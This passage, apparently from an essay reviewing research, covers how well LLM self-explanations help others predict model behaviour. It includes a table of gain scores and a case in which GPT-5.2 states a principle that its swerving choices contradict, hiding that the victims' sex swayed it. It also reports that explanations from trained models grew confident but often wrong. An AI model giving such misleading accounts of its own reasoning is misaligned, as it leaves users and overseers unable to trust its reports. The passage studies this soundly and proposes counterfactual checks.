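For instance, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error and scores 30%. Explanations from all 18 models helped on average, scoring from 11% to 37%. They helped most on a diabetes data set (43%) and least on moral dilemmas (6%). In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found similarly uneven results when models write longer answers. Explanations helped users predict summaries of news stories, but needed much improvement for medical suggestions.

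### Does the teacher know the answer?

Cooperative inference assumes that the teacher knows the target. A system explaining an image classifier can easily meet this assumption by running the classifier and reading its label. A language model that explains why it gave an answer has to report on its own workings, and the report may be wrong. If it is, good teaching makes things worse, just as a lender that is mistaken about its cutoff and picks the clearest card to convey it will leave the user certain of the wrong figure.

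Kim and colleagues concede that models generally can't explain why they behave as they do. They compare models with native speakers, who form correct sentences but can't teach the grammar behind them. For example, a model that handles long documents badly may be unable to warn anyone about it.

Mayne and colleagues looked for self-knowledge in models by replacing a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If explanations only needed to be plausible, the swap should make no difference.

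| Family | Gain score with own explanation | Gain score with another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was better in every family, by a statistically reliable margin. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the last two columns are close, and an outsider that knew only the question and the answer provided roughly 90% of the benefit. These explanations mostly convey how a capable model would probably think about such a case, and only a small part seems to come from the particular model's knowledge of itself.

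Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all the predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it follows the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. A user who believed the stated principle would have predicted the opposite and missed that the victims' sex affected the decision.

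The results look worse for behaviour that puzzles people. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended requests, rather than classification tasks. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five other language models predict the Qwen models' behaviour. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse. The explanations had become confident and specific about what would have changed the behaviour, but they were often wrong.

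On Chandra and colleagues' account, people ask "why?" because behaviour surprises them. But in the tasks where self-explanations did well, a sensible outsider could have supplied most of the explanation. When a model does something odd, an outsider's reasonable explanation is likely to be wrong, and the model's own explanation may contain little more.

The system can at least check an explanation before teaching it. For example, if the explanation is that a patient's age made no difference, software can change the age, run the model again and compare the answers. GPT-5.2's principle would have failed this test on the first attempt. The check takes only a few extra runs and doesn't depend on the model describing itself accurately, though someone still has to work out what to change.
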